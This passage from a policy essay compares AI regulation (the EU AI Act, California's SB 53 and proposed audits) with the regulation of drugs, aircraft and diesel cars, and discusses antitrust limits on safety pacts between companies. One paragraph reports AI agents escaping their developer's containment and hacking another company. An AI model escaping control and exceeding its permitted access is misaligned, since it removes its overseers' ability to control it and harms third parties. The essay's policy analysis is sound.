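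Lawsuits and wary doctors also discourage careless drug making, so the industry's general record doesn't isolate the effect of requiring approval. A better comparison comes from medicines that American regulators approve early on preliminary evidence, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. In 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 104 such approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third had at least one trial running late. The companies had completed the studies they needed to enter the market, but some were slower with the later ones. Some of these delays may not be the company's fault, since patients have little reason to join a trial of a drug they can already get.

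The safeguard is slow. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process.

Airliners also need approval before they can carry passengers, yet two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Airbus had announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered large numbers of Airbus jets in July 2011, Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on its old 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The changes affected how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest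 Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed it.

The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The congressional committee that investigated the crashes blamed both this arrangement and the pressure to catch up with Airbus.

This race involved shortcuts, but there is little sign that it was self-fulfilling. Boeing hurried because Airbus had a better product on sale, and it would have been just as far behind if it had known that Airbus was cutting no corners. Closer inspection could have prevented the shortcut by catching it, even if it didn't change what Boeing expected of Airbus. Regulators eventually grounded the aircraft around the world, and Boeing lost many billions of dollars, but even a loss that large deters poorly if managers don't expect the problem to come to light or don't recognise it themselves.

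The weakness in regulating diesel cars was what regulators measured. In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of using software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

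European law already banned such "defeat devices", but it allowed exceptions to protect the engine and left enforcement to national authorities, which tested cars in laboratories. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the American road tests, found that modern European diesels emitted on average about seven times the legal limit in real driving. Volkswagen was one of many makers whose cars polluted much less in the laboratory than on the road.

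A carmaker can buy and test a competitor's car, so each could have known that its rivals' cars were dirty on the road and seen no point in paying to make its own clean. That would fit a self-fulfilling race, though simple temptation could also explain their behavior. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission didn't find that they had colluded on defeat devices, but a secret agreement to do less suggests a worse problem, deadlock, in which all the companies prefer mutual shortcuts and the public bears the harm. Better information about each other would only have helped them keep to the agreement.

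In 2017 European regulators began testing new car models on the road as well, and emissions from new diesels fell sharply, even though the limit had already been in force for years.

### What AI laws check and punish

Current AI laws require less of developers than aviation or medicines law does. The table compares the two main laws with Amodei's proposal in the same essay, where he argues that disclosure alone is no longer enough.

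| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that triggers the main duties | 10²⁵ operations in training | 10²⁶ operations in training | A threshold still to be set |
| What developers must do | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents | Pass tests on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research |
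| Who checks | The European Commission | State officials, mainly using companies' own reports | A government agency, or private testers that the government licenses |
| Maximum consequence | A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model | A fine of $1 million per violation | The government blocks or reverses the release |

The maximum European fine, 3% of revenue, is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Suppose that one point in the running example is worth $100 million to a developer, and that the regulator catches one shortcut in four and imposes the maximum. The European fine would then raise the belief threshold from 40% to 70%, while a single Californian fine would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a point is worth $1 billion, which is plausible for a company near the front, even the European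 fine raises the threshold only to 43%. The power to withdraw a model matters more in that case, because it reduces what the winner gains by being first.

California lawmakers amended the bill to lower its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a legislative analysis by the California Assembly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

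SB 53 may affect developers more by changing what they expect of rivals than through its fines. A large developer must follow its own published framework and must not make misleading statements about whether it does, so rivals can trust what it publishes somewhat more. For example, the conditional promises in Anthropic's policy carry legal weight while they remain in place, at least where they form part of the framework. But the law does not set how much care a framework must require. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can legally lower its standards before telling competitors.

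Much of the other information never reaches competitors. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and these are exempt from public records law. The office will publish only anonymised totals about incidents, starting in 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also keeps careful companies from seeing reports that might reassure them about their rivals.

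The definition of an incident is narrow too. Legislators limited some categories to events that cause actual harm, so a model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it causes death or injury. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the event did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Near misses like this one can give a regulator evidence about who is cutting corners before anyone is hurt.

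*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a first step meant to generate evidence for later policy. It also calls for California to improve its ability to assess companies' claims and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

Several American proposals would bring outside evaluators into AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to include outside evaluators in their development process. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a similar state proposal from December. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that such evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise"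 unless companies must fix the problems evaluators find. Rubio-Licht adds that a company whose model fails an evaluation should have to make it safe or keep it off the market.

Auditors can reassure rivals only if they can report what they saw. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable in a close race, but findings about conduct, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, should need much less redaction.

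The 737 MAX is a warning about Amodei's proposal in particular, because he models it on the FAA. Private testers that depend on AI companies for fees or future work could face the same pressure as Boeing's employees did. Government inspection of the testers would help, as would letting someone other than the developer choose them.

Approval before release also protects the public less well in AI than in medicine. Unlike an unapproved drug, an unreleased AI model might leave the laboratory by itself, and its developer can use it to build a stronger one. A company could therefore gain a lead from a shortcut without selling anything.

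SB 27, a Californian bill that a state senator introduced on 7 December 2026, would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for such research. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB*, although he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Gan's model gives a reason to combine minimum safety spending with limits on research, because labs in the model that must spend more on safety race harder unless a common rule also limits their speed.

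### Developers outside the rule

Both laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, but computing power is becoming a worse guide to how capable a model is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53's main duties don't apply to such models, even when their developer is a large company covered by the law. The pseudonymous *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) concludes more broadly that international agreements which rely on monitoring large computing clusters may soon miss dangerous developers. California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions.

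A rule can still work if it doesn't cover every developer. Suppose a developer and four of its rivals face an expected fine of 1 for cutting corners, but a fifth rival is beyond the law's reach. If the developer trusts those four to be careful, it should be careful too as long as the fifth is less than 60% likely to cut corners. Without the fine, that threshold would be 40%.

With an expected fine above 3, the developer is careful whatever the outsider does. But if the outsider cuts corners, the developer gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have got in a race without the law. Every covered company then has a reason to campaign for repeal, and its government may sympathise if the outsider belongs to a military rival. A strict law that leaves out an important competitor therefore may not last, even if it makes the companies it covers careful.

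Governments can reach some foreign developers by regulating sales. The EU AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, so a foreign company that wants European customers has to comply. Regulating sales works less well for models whose weights anyone can download, and not at all for a developer that a foreign government funds to build models for its own use.

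Governments also compete through how strict their rules are. Each may prefer strict rules everywhere to lax rules everywhere, yet relax its own because it expects other countries to attract the companies or win the technology if it doesn't, and nobody can fine it for doing so. Europe's diesel rules had this weakness because a manufacturer could choose which country's authority approved a model, and every other member state had to accept the approval. An authority that became stricter alone risked losing business to its neighbours without making the air cleaner.

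Competition between American states has pushed toward both weaker and stronger AI rules. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. Other states then copied SB 53 rather than undercutting it. A large market can set a standard because companies don't want to leave it. That gives California and the European Union more influence over companies than over foreign governments, which can pay for their own AI projects.

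### Rules that are too strict, or too convenient

Regulation can also stop work that was worth doing. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reviews what happens when authorities punish unsafe development in the race model described earlier. Punishment reduces dangerous shortcuts, but it also holds back useful innovation when the risk is low enough that everyone does better by going fast. Han and his colleagues find that authorities can largely avoid this by punishing only developers that have broken a voluntary safety commitment.

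SB 53 resembles that solution because it penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks. Unlike that solution, it requires large developers to have a framework, though they can write an undemanding one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

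The objection is strong when regulators know little about the danger. But Han's review, like the model it builds on, measures usefulness by the benefit to developers and leaves out harm to the public. Voluntary commitments also help least with the most worrying developers, because a company that intends to cut corners can decline to make any.

Another objection is that large companies welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Compliance costs burden a start-up more than a company with hundreds of lawyers. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights erode their commercial advantage.

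Support for a law is weak evidence of a company's motives, because rules that bind everyone appeal both to developers that would be careful if their rivals were and to developers that want to keep rivals out. The specific rules a company supports are better evidence. A company that mainly wants protection from competition should favour costly paperwork and licences that newcomers struggle to get. One that mainly wants assurance that its rivals will be careful should accept rules that fall hardest on the leaders, such as limits on the largest training runs or audits of models that only a few companies can build.

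SB 53 falls mainly on the leaders, since its fullest duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. This answers much of the complaint that regulation burdens start-ups, but it exempts more developers from those duties. If a smaller company could build a dangerous model cheaply, that would be a reason to lower the revenue threshold, but each reduction would put some of the burden back on newcomers.

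### Agreements that the law may forbid

If government rules are slow or weak, companies could agree among themselves to be careful, but antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less, may stop them. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of three rival companies endorsed it, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly would reduce the value of what customers pay for.

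The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company that slows down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

That distinction is a problem in an assurance game, where a careful developer needs a reason to believe that its rivals will be careful too. The most obvious way to provide one is to exchange promises, which is what the lawsuit challenges. Separately, the plaintiffs will find it difficult to show that several public statements on one day amount to an agreement, since companies can express the same opinion without promising each other anything.

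A good motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead engineers to do cheap, hurried work and endanger the public, much like the argument for a pact on AI safety. The court rejected this argument, holding that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". On this view, Congress has to make any exception for an industry in which competition is dangerous.

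The German carmakers' agreement shows why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. Outsiders would struggle to tell a pact to do more safety work from a pact to spend less on research and keep prices high, and companies could use the same meetings for both. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to some kinds of cooperation than to others. Competitors often write technical safety standards together, and a company can publish its own test results without any agreement. Agreeing to limit how fast products improve is legally much riskier, because the speed of improvement is part of what customers are buying.

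OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a middle course. As Kaplan describes it, each company would individually adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Separate promises may be easier to defend in court than a joint one, although a plaintiff could cite the word "common" as a sign of coordination. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and keep improving its models that way.

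Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Even if the Justice Department assured companies that it would not sue, private customers still could, as they did in the September case. Congress could protect the talks by passing an exemption. A legal limit would make an agreement unnecessary if the companies all believed it would be enforced, because each could then expect its rivals to obey it.
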